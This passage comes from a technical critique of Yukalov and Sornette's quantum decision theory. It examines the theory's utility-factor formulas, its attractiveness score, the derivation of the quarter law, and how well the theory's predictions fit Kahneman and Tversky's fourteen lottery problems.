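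Yukalov and Sornette assume β = 0 when they apply the theory to Kahneman and Tversky's problems. The fullest defence of this value is in *Quantum Probabilities as Behavioral Probabilities* (Yukalov and Sornette, 2017). They argue that a deeply uncertain person rules nothing out, including a "miracle" with infinite utility or a disaster such as the person's own death. The average utility could then be infinite, and the expression they minimise makes sense only if β is zero.

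This argument suits the St. Petersburg paradox, where the lottery has an infinite expected value. *A Resolution of St. Petersburg Paradox* (Yukalov, 2021) considers how to estimate the belief parameter in that case. The argument does not suit a choice between lotteries worth 3.2 and 3, because their average must lie between these two numbers however uncertain the person feels. One could still justify β = 0 more simply, as a decision to impose no condition on the average.

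When β = 0, however, minimising the Kullback-Leibler information leaves the prior unchanged as the utility factor, and the numerical values depend entirely on the choice of λ.

### Two gains or two losses

For two lotteries and β = 0, the 2018 article has three formulas:

f₁ = U₁ / (U₁ + U₂) if neither expected utility is negative

f₁ = |U₂| / (|U₁| + |U₂|) if both are negative

f₁ = U₁|U₂| / (U₁|U₂| + 1) if U₁ is positive and U₂ is negative

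In each case, f₂ = 1 − f₁. Yukalov and Sornette write the formula for losses in an equivalent form, as one minus lottery 1's share of the total loss.

The utility function is linear, so expected utility equals expected value. With payoffs in thousands, the 1979 pair of lotteries and its mirror image in losses have the following utility factors.

| Option | U | λ | f | Share choosing it in 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
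| Gain 4 with probability 0.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.516 | 20% |
| Gain 3 for certain | 3 | 3 | 0.484 | 80% |
| Lose 4 with probability 0.8 | −3.2 | 0.313 | 0.484 | 92% |
| Lose 3 for certain | −3 | 0.333 | 0.516 | 8% |

In both cases, the utility factor slightly favours the option that most people rejected. The attraction factor must therefore offset this small difference and account for the whole majority. Its value is −0.316 for the risky gain and +0.436 for the risky loss.

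A curved utility function would make little difference. With u(x) = x^a, the ratio of the two expected utilities for gains is 0.8 × (4/3)^a. As a falls towards zero, the ratio falls towards 0.8 and the utility factor of the gamble towards 0.444, so no positive exponent brings the factor near the observed 20 per cent. In expected utility theory, a small difference in utility decides the choice completely, while at β = 0 it changes only a few people's choices.

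When both expected utilities have the same sign, the utility factors depend only on their ratio, so the currency has no effect. Yukalov and Sornette mention this as the advantage of a linear utility function. Dividing both probabilities of winning by four also leaves the factors unchanged, so a 20 per cent chance of 4 and a 25 per cent chance of 3 again have utility factors of 0.516 and 0.484.

Adding a constant to every utility changes the utility factor. If both lotteries are worth 100 more, the better one has a utility factor of 103.2/206.2, or 0.5005. Expected utility theory gives the same choices whatever constant we add, so it doesn't determine which utility should count as zero. The utility factor requires that zero point and can depend heavily on it. A lottery worth nothing has a utility factor of zero even if the alternative is worth one cent. Yukalov and Sornette intend this for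 gains, since in both their 2016 and 2017 articles they require the utility factor to be zero when the expected utility is zero.

### One gain and one loss

The formulas depend on the sign of a lottery's expected utility, not on the signs of its payoffs. An even chance of winning 50 or losing 20 is a mixed lottery, but it counts as positive because its expected value is 15. A choice between two mixed lotteries that are both positive in this sense uses the formula for gains. The formula for opposite signs applies only when one lottery has positive expected utility and the other has negative.

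Suppose that one lottery has an expected utility of +0.5 and the other of −0.5. The product U₁|U₂| is 0.25, so the better lottery has a utility factor of 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. According to the formula, four people in five would choose the lottery with the negative expected utility if they went by utility alone, even though the choice should then be easy.

If these amounts are in thousands of dollars, converting them to dollars changes the expected utilities to +500 and −500. Their product is then 250,000, and the better lottery has a utility factor of 0.999996. In units of 500 dollars, the expected utilities are +1 and −1, and the utility factor is 0.5. The lotteries are the same in each case, but the utility factor can take any value between zero and one depending on the unit.

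Yukalov and Sornette consider units briefly in the 2018 article. They remark that one could divide by a monetary unit M to make the scale values pure numbers, so that λ is U/M for gains and M/|U| for losses, and they conclude that the unit does not matter. With two gains or two losses, M does cancel. But with one of each, the formula becomes

f₁ = U₁|U₂| / (U₁|U₂| + M²)

and the unit remains. The better lottery has a utility factor below one half whenever U₁|U₂| is smaller than M².

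One could keep the formula by treating M as a psychological quantity, a sum of money that feels neither large nor small. The theory would then have a parameter to estimate, although Yukalov and Sornette present its predictions as free of fitting parameters. No value of M can solve another problem, which appears when one lottery improves from a loss to a gain while the other stays the same. In the next table, the alternative is a sure loss of 1, and amounts are in thousands of dollars. The values come from the published formulas with U₂ = −1 and β = 0.

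| Expected utility of lottery 1 | Utility factor of lottery 1 |
|---|---|
| −2 | 0.333 |
| −0.5 | 0.667 |
| −0.01 | 0.990 |
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.667 |

When the alternative is a sure loss of 1,000 dollars, the utility factor is 0.99 for losing 10 dollars, zero for losing nothing, and 0.01 for winning 10 dollars. This violates the requirement that the utility factor never decrease when expected utility rises. The drop occurs because the scale value of a loss, 1/|U|, grows without limit as the loss shrinks towards zero, while the scale for gains starts at zero.

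The case of exactly zero is common because it covers every offer that a person can refuse. Refusing has a scale value of zero. An even chance of winning 202 dollars or losing 100 has an expected value of 51 dollars, and accepting it has a utility factor of one. If the possible gain is only 90 dollars, the expected value is −5 dollars, but accepting still has a utility factor of one. If the expected value is exactly zero, both scale values are zero and the formula is undefined.

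Within the quantum formalism, the attraction factor cannot correct a utility factor of zero for refusing, because a choice probability cannot exceed the utility factor times the number of modes. The predicted probability of refusing either bet is therefore also zero. But 202 dollars was the median gain that Tversky and Kahneman's respondents demanded, so about half of them wanted at least that much.

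A positive β helps only partly. For expected utilities of +0.5 and −0.5, the better lottery has a utility factor above one half once β exceeds 1.39 (in the same units). But an option worth exactly zero has a scale value of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by an exponential. If the alternative is a sure loss, the better option's utility factor is therefore zero however large β becomes, so letting β go to infinity does not restore expected utility theory in this case.

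The problem does not affect the predictions in the 2018 article, because they do not use the formula for opposite signs. Each of the article's fourteen choice problems offers either two lotteries with gains or two with losses, and the payoffs in its prisoner's dilemma are non-negative.

### Other versions of the rule

Yukalov and Sornette present their 2017 article as extending their theory to losses, although their 2016 article already contains the formula for two losses. Neither article covers sets of lotteries whose expected utilities differ in sign. In 2017, Yukalov and Sornette note that such sets exist, but they consider only sets in which all the signs agree. They derive the formulas for gains and losses separately. For gains, the utility factor has to vanish at zero utility. For losses, it has to vanish only when the loss is infinite, and it rises as the loss shrinks. Each condition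 is reasonable within its own domain, but the two conflict at zero, where the 2018 formula joins the domains.

Restricting the rule to options with equal signs avoids the failure by excluding many ordinary decisions, such as whether to turn down an unfavourable bet. In the 2026 article, Yukalov and Yukalova return to the general rule and define an option's scale value as U if its expected utility U is positive and 1/|U| if it is negative. For expected utilities of +0.5 and −0.5, this definition again gives 0.2.

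In *Quantification of emotions in decision making*, Yukalov (2022) keeps the formulas for two gains and two losses but handles opposite signs differently. He proposes adding "a minimal available wealth" to all the utilities so that none is negative, then using the formula for gains. The better lottery then always has the larger utility factor, and the result doesn't depend on the units as long as one converts the wealth along with the payoffs.

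The result now depends on the amount of wealth. For expected utilities of +0.5 and −0.5 and a wealth of w, the better lottery has a utility factor of (w + 0.5)/(2w). This is 0.75 if the wealth is 1, 0.55 if it is 5, and 0.5025 if it is 100. If "minimal" means the smallest addition that removes the negative sign, w is 0.5 and the utility factor is one. The worse of two lotteries would then always have a utility of zero after the addition, and the rule would become deterministic whenever the signs differ.

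The shift does not repair the break at zero as long as the separate formula for losses remains. When the alternative is again a sure loss of 1 and wealth is 5, an option worth −0.01 still falls under the formula for two losses and has a utility factor of 0.990. An option worth zero falls under the shifted formula and has a utility factor of 5/9, or 0.556. Removing a ten-dollar loss therefore still makes the option much less likely to be chosen on grounds of utility, though its utility factor no longer drops to zero.

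Adding wealth in every case, including those with two gains or two losses, would remove the break, but it would also change the results of the separate formulas. With a wealth of 5, the risky loss in the 1979 problem would have a utility factor of 0.474 instead of 0.484. Every prediction would also require knowing the person's wealth.

A logistic utility factor with a positive β avoids the break without using wealth, because the exponential is positive and increasing for utilities of either sign, but it requires estimating β. Kovalenko and colleagues use logit-CPT as the utility factor, which requires similar estimation.

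## The attraction factor: its sign and its size

The quantum formalism does not determine the sign or the size of the attraction factor. In their 2018 article, Yukalov and Sornette therefore add one rule to decide which lottery gets the positive attraction factor and another to set its size.

### Scoring the lotteries

The sign depends on a score that Yukalov and Sornette call attractiveness. For a lottery with payoffs x₁, x₂, … and probabilities p₁, p₂, … the score is

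a = x₁ × 10^p₁ + x₂ × 10^p₂ + …

This score multiplies each payoff by 10 to the power of its probability, whereas expected value multiplies it by the probability itself. The multiplier is close to 1 for a very unlikely payoff, 3.16 for one with an even chance and 10 for a certain one.

The attraction index divides each score by the combined size of all the scores. For two lotteries,

α₁ = a₁ / (|a₁| + |a₂|)

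The lottery with the higher index gets the positive attraction factor. Dividing both scores by the same positive number does not change their order, so one can read the sign directly from the scores. The choice of currency does not affect the sign.

For the 1979 pair, with payoffs in thousands, the gamble scores 4 × 10^0.8 = 25.24, since its chance of winning nothing adds zero. The sure gain scores 3 × 10 = 30. The next table uses an attraction factor of 0.25.

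| Option | Score a | Index α | f | q | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 4 with probability 0.8 | 25.24 | 0.457 | 0.516 | −0.25 | 27% |
| Gain 3 for certain | 30 | 0.543 | 0.484 | 0.25 | 73% |
| Lose 4 with probability 0.8 | −25.24 | −0.457 | 0.484 | 0.25 | 73% |
| Lose 3 for certain | −30 | −0.543 | 0.516 | −0.25 | 27% |

The rule predicts the majority's choice in both problems, though the majorities were larger, at 80 and 92 per cent. Turning gains into losses changes the sign of all the scores and so reverses their order. The reflection effect therefore follows from the formula without further assumptions.

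The formula also accounts for people's preference for long shots. A gamble that pays x with probability p scores x × 10^p, while a sure payment of its expected value, px, scores 10px. The gamble scores higher when p is below about 0.137, and the sure payment scores higher above that. For losses, the order is reversed. This is the fourfold pattern that Tversky and Kahneman found in 1992, and the preference switches at a plausible probability.

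Two lotteries can have the same score. For example, a 25 per cent chance of 6 scores 10.67, and so does a lottery with a 25 per cent chance of 4 and a 25 per cent chance of 2. If the tied scores are positive or zero, Yukalov and Sornette favour the lottery whose smallest gain is less probable. Zero counts as a gain here, and its probability is 0.75 in the first lottery and 0.5 in the second, so the second is more attractive. If the tied scores are negative, they favour the lottery whose smallest loss is more probable. When the payoffs in the example are losses, the smallest loss is zero, so they favour the lottery with the single loss of 6. In his 2022 article, Yukalov instead subtracts the number of possible losses from the number of possible gains and favours the lottery with the larger result. Both methods give the same answers for these two ties.

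The tie rules apply only when the scores are exactly equal. If the payoff of 6,000 becomes 6,001, the first lottery has the higher score, and the share predicted to choose it jumps from 25 to 75 per cent. Predictions jump similarly wherever two scores cross. For example, the theory predicts that 81 per cent will choose the 80 per cent chance of 4,000 over a sure gain of 2,520, but that only 31 per cent will choose it over a sure gain of 2,530.

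### The reasons for the formula

Yukalov and Sornette reason that a lottery attracts people more if its gain is larger or more probable. People also dislike uncertainty, so a more predictable lottery should attract them more. Yukalov and Sornette justify giving probabilities more weight than payoffs by citing research by Kim, Seligman and Kable. They conclude from it that people choosing between lotteries attend mainly to the probabilities. This would support many formulas that emphasise probability, not only an exponential one. The only reason they give for the number 10 is that we use a decimal number system.

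Yukalov later replaced 10 with 30 and gave an argument for the new number. He starts with a gain that has a probability of 0.75, the midpoint of the range from one half to one, which he regards as quite certain. He then multiplies the payoff by λ and divides the probability by λ, which leaves the expected value unchanged. For moderate λ people prefer the safer lottery, and he assumes that their preference switches at λ = 10. At that point the two scores should be equal, so the base b must satisfy

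b^p = λ × b^(p/λ), which gives b = λ^(λ/[(λ − 1)p])

With p = 0.75 and λ = 10, b is 30.

Yukalov cites real-life lotteries as evidence that a large prize can outweigh a small probability. But their jackpots are far less likely to be won than the prize in his calculation, which has a 7.5 per cent chance, so they do not show that the switch occurs at λ = 10. If it occurred at λ = 5, the base would be 15, and at λ = 20 it would be 67. The new base of 30 also makes long shots less attractive. A gamble now scores higher than its expected value only if its probability is below about 0.04, but the median student in 1992 valued a one-in-ten chance of 50 dollars well above its expected value. Yukalov and Yukalova still use the base of 30 in their 2026 article.

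### A lottery that is worse in every case

A basic test for any theory of choice is whether it respects dominance. If one option pays more than another whatever happens, people who notice this should choose it.

Suppose lottery A has ten possible payoffs, 0.96, 0.97 and so on up to 1.05, each with probability 0.1. Option B pays 1.10 for certain, which is more than the best payoff in A. The payoffs in A add up to 10.05, and multiplying this by 10^0.1, or 1.259, gives A a score of 12.65. B's score is 1.10 times 10, or 11. The expected values are 1.005 for A and 1.10 for B, which give A a utility factor of 0.477. Adding an attraction factor of 0.25, the theory predicts that about 73 per cent of people will choose A.

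The theory makes the corresponding mistake for losses. It predicts that 73 per cent of people will choose a certain loss of 1.10 over a lottery in which they can lose at most 1.05.

The mistake arises because the multipliers have no fixed total. Suppose we divide a sure payoff of 1 into k almost equal payoffs, each with probability 1/k. The score is then about k × 10^(1/k), which is 10 for the undivided payoff, 6.3 for two parts, 9.7 for seven and 10.7 for eight, and grows without limit as k increases. Dividing the payoff therefore makes it less attractive, as intended, for two to seven parts, but more attractive for eight or more.

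Yukalov presents his 2022 version as a method for lotteries with close utilities. Neither that restriction nor the base of 30 removes the problem. An example is the choice between a 20 per cent chance of 100 and a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of 99 and a 10 per cent chance of 95. The expected values are 20 and 19.4, which are closer in relative terms than those in the 1979 pair. With a base of 30, the first lottery scores 197 and the second scores 273, so the theory predicts that 74 per cent will choose the second, although it is inferior.

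Cumulative probabilities removed a related defect from the 1979 version of prospect theory, but the attractiveness score has no such correction. Assuming that people discard dominated options before they compare scores would not fully solve the problem. In the first example, raising the best payoff in A from 1.05 to 1.11 would remove the dominance, and the theory would again predict that 73 per cent choose A.

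The score can even depend on payoffs that cannot occur. Favre and colleagues list every amount in a choice problem under both lotteries, with probability zero where necessary. Since 10^0 is 1, each zero-probability entry would add its full amount to the score. A 20 per cent chance of 50 scores 79 and a sure 5 scores 50, but including the impossible payoffs changes these scores to 84 and 100 and reverses the signs of the attraction factors. Leaving out payoffs with probability zero avoids this, but a payoff with one chance in a million still adds about its full amount.

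### The quarter law

The second rule, the quarter law, gives the average size of the attraction factor. In *How brains make decisions*, Yukalov and Sornette (2014) state that if we average each option's attraction factor over many people and then ignore the signs, the mean over the options is 1/4. Individuals can differ from this value. *Conditions for Quantum Interference in Cognitive Sciences* (2013) stresses that the law is a theoretical result as well as an empirical one.

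The derivation in the 2018 article begins with ignorance. The attraction factor lies somewhere between −1 and 1, and if nothing else is known, every value in this range is equally likely. The range has a length of 2, so the probability density is 1/2 throughout. Yukalov and Sornette then calculate

∫ from 0 to 1 of q × ½ dq = ¼

This integral covers only the positive values. The negative values contribute another quarter, so the mean size of q is 1/2.

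Favre and colleagues use the same integral but interpret it as the average attraction factor of the more attractive lottery. Averaging over only the positive values of q also requires dividing the integral by the probability that q is positive, which is 1/2. That average is again 1/2.

In their 2016 article, Yukalov and Sornette give a derivation that they call probably the simplest. They build a density with two spikes for each option, one at q and one at −q, and divide by the number of options. Each spike has an area of 1, so the total area is 2, but they set it to 1. With the correct total, the uniform density has a height of 1 instead of 1/2, and their integral gives 1/2.

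Yukalov and Sornette also argue, in *Manipulating decision making of typical agents* (2014), that the quarter law holds for a wide class of distributions. Favre and colleagues list a symmetric beta distribution, a quadratic one and a triangular one as examples. In all three, the size of q is distributed symmetrically around 1/2, so its mean is 1/2. Integrating over only the positive values halves this to 1/4. The agreement between the distributions therefore doesn't independently support the quarter law.

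The starting range is also too wide, because with two modes of hesitation the size of q cannot exceed the smaller of f and 1 − f. If every value within that limit is equally likely, the mean size is half the limit, which is 0.25 when f is one half but only 0.1 when f is 0.2 or 0.8.

In 2022, Yukalov gave a new derivation that avoids the one-sided integral. The attraction factor of an attractive option lies between 0 and 1 − f, and he takes the midpoint, (1 − f)/2. For an unattractive option, the midpoint is −f/2. He then treats f as unknown and replaces it with 1/2, the midpoint of its range, which gives 1/4 and −1/4. But the theory already gives f for these lotteries. The table shows the results of using that value instead.

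| Utility factor f of the more attractive lottery | Mean size of q, uniform within the two-mode limit | Midpoint (1 − f)/2 | Quarter law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 after the cut-off at 1 |

The three columns agree only at f = 0.5. If we used the midpoints throughout, the more attractive lottery would have a choice probability of f + (1 − f)/2, which exceeds one half for any positive f. A majority would then always choose that lottery, however poor its expected value.

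Yukalov keeps the fixed value of 0.25 and replaces any prediction below zero with zero and any above one with one. The value of 0.25 is a reasonable guess for evenly matched lotteries, such as those in the 1979 pair, but neither his derivation nor the two-mode limit supports it for lotteries with very different utilities.

### An adjustment for difficult choices

Yukalov and Sornette expect attraction to be stronger when the lotteries are hard to separate by utility. For two lotteries, they measure the difference between the utility factors by

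δf = 2|f₁ − f₂| × 100%

They call a choice irresolute if δf is below 1 per cent. They justify this threshold by noting that one could also measure the difference by some power of δf, and they require the threshold to be the same number for every power. The only positive number that equals all its powers is 1, and they express δf in per cent, so they conclude that the threshold is 1 per cent. But the same argument would give a threshold of 1, or 100 per cent, if they expressed δf as a plain fraction, and 0.1 per cent if they expressed it in parts per thousand.

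Let ν be the share of irresolute choices in a set of problems. Yukalov and Sornette replace the uniform density with one proportional to

|q|^ν × (1 − |q|)^(1 − ν)

If some of the choices are irresolute, this density is zero at q = 0, so a complete absence of attraction has probability zero. If some are not irresolute, it is also zero at q = −1 and q = 1. Integrating over the positive values gives a typical size of

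(1 + ν)/6

The predicted size of the attraction factor rises from 1/6 when no choice is irresolute to 1/3 when all are, with a midpoint of 1/4. Nine of the fourteen problems in the 2018 article are irresolute, so the predicted size for that set is 0.274.

This calculation again leaves out the negative values. The full mean is (1 + ν)/3, or 0.548 for the fourteen problems. With an attraction factor of that size, the predicted share for the more attractive of two equally useful lotteries would exceed 100 per cent.

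Using one ν for the whole set also makes each prediction depend on the other questions in the study. The 1979 choice between the sure 3,000 and the gamble is not irresolute, because its δf is more than 6 per cent. If it were the only question, ν would be zero and the theory would predict that 35 per cent take the gamble. When it is one of the fourteen problems, the theory predicts 24 per cent.

One could avoid this by using 1/3 for each irresolute problem and 1/6 for each of the others, but the observed choices show little sign that the size of q differs in this way. Calculated from the shares that Yukalov and Sornette report, its average is 0.29 for the nine irresolute problems and 0.26 for the other five.

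### Three or more lotteries

When there are more than two lotteries, Yukalov and Sornette rank them by attraction index and give them equally spaced attraction factors. The factors must add up to zero, so they are centred on zero, and their average size determines the spacing. If the average size is 1/4, the factors are as follows:

| Number of lotteries | Attraction factors, from most to least attractive |
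|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4, −1/4 |
| 3 | 3/8, 0, −3/8 |
| 4 | 3/8, 1/8, −1/8, −3/8 |

Yukalov and Yukalova give the same values in 2026 and add that every choice probability must stay between zero and one. But these values can break that condition even when all the lotteries are equally useful. With three such lotteries, each utility factor is 1/3, and the least attractive lottery has a choice probability of 1/3 − 3/8 = −0.042. With four, it is −0.125. Replacing these negative probabilities with zero makes the total exceed one, so the other probabilities also need adjusting.

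With nine or more lotteries, the quarter law is impossible. A negative attraction factor can at most cancel a lottery's utility factor, and the utility factors sum to 1, so the negative attraction factors sum to at least −1. The positive ones balance them, so they sum to at most 1. The absolute values of all the attraction factors therefore sum to at most 2, and their average over N lotteries is at most 2/N. For nine lotteries this limit is 0.22, which is below the quarter law's 0.25.

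### Sure and risky gains in the 2016 test

Even without a sound derivation, 0.25 could be a good empirical estimate. Favre and colleagues tested it on data that co-author Amrei Wittwer had collected for a doctoral thesis in 2009. Twenty-seven people, with an average age of about 26, each made 200 choices between a gamble and a sure gain. The gamble paid 50 Swiss francs with a probability between 0.05 and 0.9, and otherwise nothing. The sure gain was always less than 50 francs. Participants imagined they were making a bank investment, and at the end received the result of one randomly selected choice.

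The utility factor of the gamble was its share of the total expected value, 50p/(50p + x), where p is the probability of winning 50 francs and x is the sure gain. For example, a 40 per cent chance of 50 francs has a utility factor of 0.667 against a sure 10 francs. Few of the choices were repeated often enough to estimate a probability, so Favre and colleagues grouped choices with nearly the same utility factor. In each group, they calculated q by subtracting the utility factor from the share of choices in favour of the gamble.

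They left out groups in which everyone, or no one, took the gamble, arguing that the cut-off at zero and one could hide a larger attraction factor. But the quantum formula has no such cut-off. Since p = f + q exactly, a choice probability of zero means q = −f.

Favre and colleagues found that the average size of q was 0.17 when they pooled all participants, and 0.21 when they averaged each person's values first and then took the mean across people. They describe both results as agreeing with the quarter law because 0.25 lies within one standard deviation of each. But the standard deviation measures how much individual values vary, and the appropriate measure of uncertainty about a mean is the standard error. The pooled average is about six standard errors below 0.25, and the average across people is about four below.

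Favre and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is larger than the standard error. They attribute the gap to an unrepresentative sample, since the quarter law assumes no prior information about the people who choose. They doubt that more participants of the same kind would close the gap and recommend a larger and more diverse sample.

The result was closer to the quarter law's prediction when the two options had equal expected values. Across 224 such choices, the attraction factor of the gamble was −0.29, so 21 per cent of the choices were for the gamble, compared with the predicted 25 per cent.

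This result also confirmed the sign, but Favre and colleagues were testing an older rule from 2014, which did not use powers of ten. Under that rule, a sure gain always has the positive attraction factor when the utilities are close. The 2018 score gives the same sign unless the probability of winning 50 francs is below about 0.14, when it gives the gamble the positive factor. The average of −0.29 combines gambles with different probabilities, so it cannot show which rule is better.

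Individuals often departed from the quarter law. Favre and colleagues show the choices of four participants, and the law fits at most one of them. One seems to have calculated the expected values and consistently chosen the option with the higher one. Another strongly preferred the sure gain until the gamble's utility factor was high. A third made many choices that looked random. The fourth, whose choices came closest to the law, moved gradually from the sure gain to the gamble as the gamble's utility factor rose.

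As a group, the fourteen men switched to the gamble at utility factors between 0.50 and 0.55, and the thirteen women did so at factors between 0.55 and 0.66. The women also differed more from one another. Favre and colleagues warn that the sample is too small to generalise about either sex. They suggest that people may follow a small number of distinct strategies, which future studies could try to identify.

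The participant who followed expected value raises a problem for the interpretation of q. This person always takes the gamble when its utility factor f is above one half, and never when it is below. The size of q is then the smaller of f and 1 − f. If the utility factors are spread evenly between zero and one, and we include the unanimous choices, the average size is 0.25. Someone whose feelings play no part in the choice would therefore obey the quarter law on average. The size of q measures how far choices depart from the theory's probabilistic utility rule, and either emotion or consistent calculation can produce that departure.

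Later support for the quarter law comes from a larger experiment by Murphy and ten Brincke, in which 142 people answered 91 choice problems twice, two weeks apart. Yukalov found an average size of 0.22 for each kind of problem (gains, losses and mixed). But he included only problems in which the observed share differed from the utility factor by more than 0.1 in at least one session. This raises the average by removing the problems with the smallest attraction factors. Yukalov and Yukalova count 67 problems in the analysis. If the other 24 all had attraction factors below 0.1, the average for the whole set was at most about 0.19, which is close to what Favre and colleagues found.

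## Predictions for fourteen problems with gains or losses

Quantum decision theory can predict how many people will choose each of two lotteries, given rules for the utility factor and for the sign and size of the attraction factor. Yukalov and Sornette (2018) test these rules on fourteen choice problems that Kahneman and Tversky used in *Prospect Theory* (1979) to argue against expected utility theory. Seven problems involve gains and seven involve losses. Nine of the fourteen are irresolute, so the attraction factor is plus or minus 0.274 in every problem.

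The table gives payoffs in thousands, with their probabilities in brackets. Any remaining probability pays nothing.

| Problem | Lottery 1 | Lottery 2 | Predicted share for lottery 1 | Observed share | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 (0.33), 2.4 (0.66) | 2.4 (1) | 23% | 18% | 5 |
| 2 | 2.5 (0.33) | 2.4 (0.34) | 78% | 83% | 5 |
| 3 | 4 (0.8) | 3 (1) | 24% | 20% | 4 |
| 4 | 4 (0.2) | 3 (0.25) | 79% | 65% | 14 |
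| 5 | 6 (0.45) | 3 (0.9) | 23% | 14% | 9 |
| 6 | 6 (0.001) | 3 (0.002) | 77% | 73% | 4 |
| 7 | 6 (0.25) | 4 (0.25), 2 (0.25) | 23% | 18% | 5 |
| 8 | −4 (0.8) | −3 (1) | 76% | 92% | 16 |
| 9 | −4 (0.2) | −3 (0.25) | 21% | 42% | 21 |
| 10 | −3 (0.9) | −6 (0.45) | 23% | 8% | 15 |
| 11 | −3 (0.002) | −6 (0.001) | 77% | 70% | 7 |
| 12 | −1 (0.5) | −0.5 (1) | 77% | 69% | 8 |
| 13 | −6 (0.25) | −4 (0.25), −2 (0.25) | 77% | 70% | 7 |
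| 14 | −5 (0.001) | −0.005 (1) | 23% | 17% | 6 |

### How the predictions arise

Problems 3 and 8 offer the familiar choice between 4,000 with probability 0.8 and a certain 3,000, as gains in Problem 3 and as losses in Problem 8. The predicted share of people choosing the gamble is 0.516 − 0.274 = 0.242 in Problem 3, where 20 per cent chose it, and 0.484 + 0.274 = 0.758 in Problem 8, where 92 per cent did.

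The predicted majority is 75.8 per cent in both problems. Turning gains into losses changes f into 1 − f and reverses the sign of q, so the theory always predicts equally large majorities for a problem and its mirror image. Five of the loss problems (8, 9, 10, 11 and 13) are mirror images of gain problems. If the theory is right about the gains and people show the reflection effect, it must also be right about these five. The fourteen problems therefore include only nine distinct ones.

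Problem 4 is Problem 3 with both chances of winning divided by four. This divides both expected utilities by four, so expected utility theory requires the same preference, yet most people switched to the larger payoff. The score explains the switch. In Problem 3, the probability multiplier is 10 for the sure payment and 6.31 for the larger payoff. Their ratio is 1.58, which exceeds the payoff ratio of 4 to 3, so the sure payment has the higher score. In Problem 4, the multipliers are 1.78 and 1.58. Their ratio is only 1.12, so the larger payoff has the higher score.

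Problems 1 and 2 work like the money managers' bets on the Dow Jones index. Both lotteries in Problem 1 include a 66 per cent chance of 2,400, and removing it gives Problem 2. This lowers the score of the sure 2,400 from 24 to 5.25 and the score of the other lottery from 16.32 to 5.34, so the other lottery now scores higher.

The worst prediction is for Problem 9, a choice between a 20 per cent chance of losing 4,000 (lottery 1) and a 25 per cent chance of losing 3,000 (lottery 2). The expected losses are 800 and 750, which give lottery 1 a utility factor of 0.484. Its score of −6.34 is below lottery 2's −5.33, so the prediction is 0.484 − 0.274 = 0.210. The share who chose lottery 1 was 42 per cent, which is 21 points above the prediction but only 6 points below the utility factor alone.

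No rule based only on the difference between the two attraction indices, such as making q smaller when they are close, could fit all four of Problems 3, 4, 8 and 9. The indices differ by 0.086 in each problem, but the observed sizes of q are 0.32, 0.13, 0.44 and 0.06.

### Right majorities, rough percentages

The theory predicts the majority correctly in all fourteen problems. The two lotteries differ in expected value in only six problems, and the majority chose the one with the higher expected value in three of those. In Problem 9, however, the majority is uncertain, because 58 per cent of 100 people is only 1.6 standard errors above one half.

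The mean error is 9 percentage points and the median is 7. Yukalov and Sornette say this is within the experiment's statistical accuracy, which they put at about 10 points. But with 100 respondents, the standard error of a share near 77 per cent is only about 4 points. If the predictions were exactly right, sampling alone would produce a mean error of about 3 points.

The errors are also uneven, averaging 6.6 points for gains and 11.5 for losses. The predictions for problems 4, 8, 9 and 10 are off by 3.4 to 5.2 standard errors. *Manipulating decision making of typical agents* reports that some groups had fewer than 100 members, but even with 70 respondents these four errors would be close to three standard errors or more. The theory predicts the direction of these choices correctly but the percentages only roughly.

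The test provides almost no evidence about the utility factor, because Kahneman and Tversky chose lotteries with nearly equal expected values, so f is always between 0.484 and 0.516. Replacing every f with one half would reduce the mean error from 9.0 to 8.6 points. The set also contains no mixed lotteries and no expected utilities of opposite sign. With f so close to one half, the two-mode limit that Kovalenko and colleagues derived would also allow almost any result.

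Yukalov and Sornette put more weight on the average size of q, which is 0.275 in the data and 0.274 in the theory, an agreement they call beautiful. But the observed sizes range from 0.06 to 0.44, and the standard error of their mean is about 0.03, so the data are also consistent with 0.25 or 0.30. Kahneman and Tversky also picked these problems to demonstrate violations of expected utility theory, and problems with striking violations tend to have large attraction factors. The 2020 replication found weaker effects, which would make the attraction factors smaller.

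### No fitted parameters?

Yukalov and Sornette stress that their predictions involve no fitting parameters. This is true in the narrow sense that they did not run a numerical fit, and anyone can count the irresolute problems without knowing what people chose. But the choices had been in print for almost forty years when they settled on these rules, so the known results could have influenced which rules they chose.

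They had also worked with the same problems before, in a 2014 article where they predicted the seven gain problems with a q of 0.25 and a different rule for its sign. They divided lottery 1's largest gain by lottery 2's, divided the probability of lottery 2's smallest gain by that of lottery 1's, and multiplied the two results. Lottery 1 was the more attractive if the product exceeded one. This rule also gave the right majority in all seven problems, so the data do not favour the newer score over it.

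One of those seven successes depended on which lottery was labelled 1. In Problem 7 the product is one, and the 2014 rule then treats lottery 1 as less attractive. If we swap the labels, the product is still one, so the rule favours the other lottery. The 2018 scores are also tied in Problem 7 and in its mirror image, Problem 13. The newer tie rules do not depend on the labels, but they decide only these two of the fourteen problems.

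Yukalov and Sornette had already compared 0.274 with 0.275 for the same fourteen problems in their 2017 article, so the size of q was not a new prediction in 2018 either. They added there that the result does not change if the threshold for an irresolute choice is anywhere between 0.8 and 1.2 per cent. With unrounded utility factors, though, the difference in Problem 2 is 1.097 per cent, so a threshold of 1.1 per cent would make ten problems irresolute and raise q to 0.286.

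Such changes have little effect on the accuracy. The mean error would be 9.4 points with the plain quarter law and 8.4 with the best single value of q, about 0.32. Most of the remaining error comes from giving every problem the same q. The predictions succeed mostly because of the signs.

### The base of ten and two slips

Any base b between 4.67 and 59.3 for the score predicts the majority choice correctly in every problem. The lower limit comes from Problem 5, where b^0.45 must exceed 2, and the upper limit comes from Problem 2, where b^0.01 must be below 2.5/2.4.

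This makes the result more robust, but we cannot use the fourteen problems to determine whether 10 is the right base. A mathematician might well have chosen e instead, about 2.718, which is the usual base for an exponential. With that base, the theory predicts the wrong majority in Problems 1, 3, 5, 8, 10 and 12.

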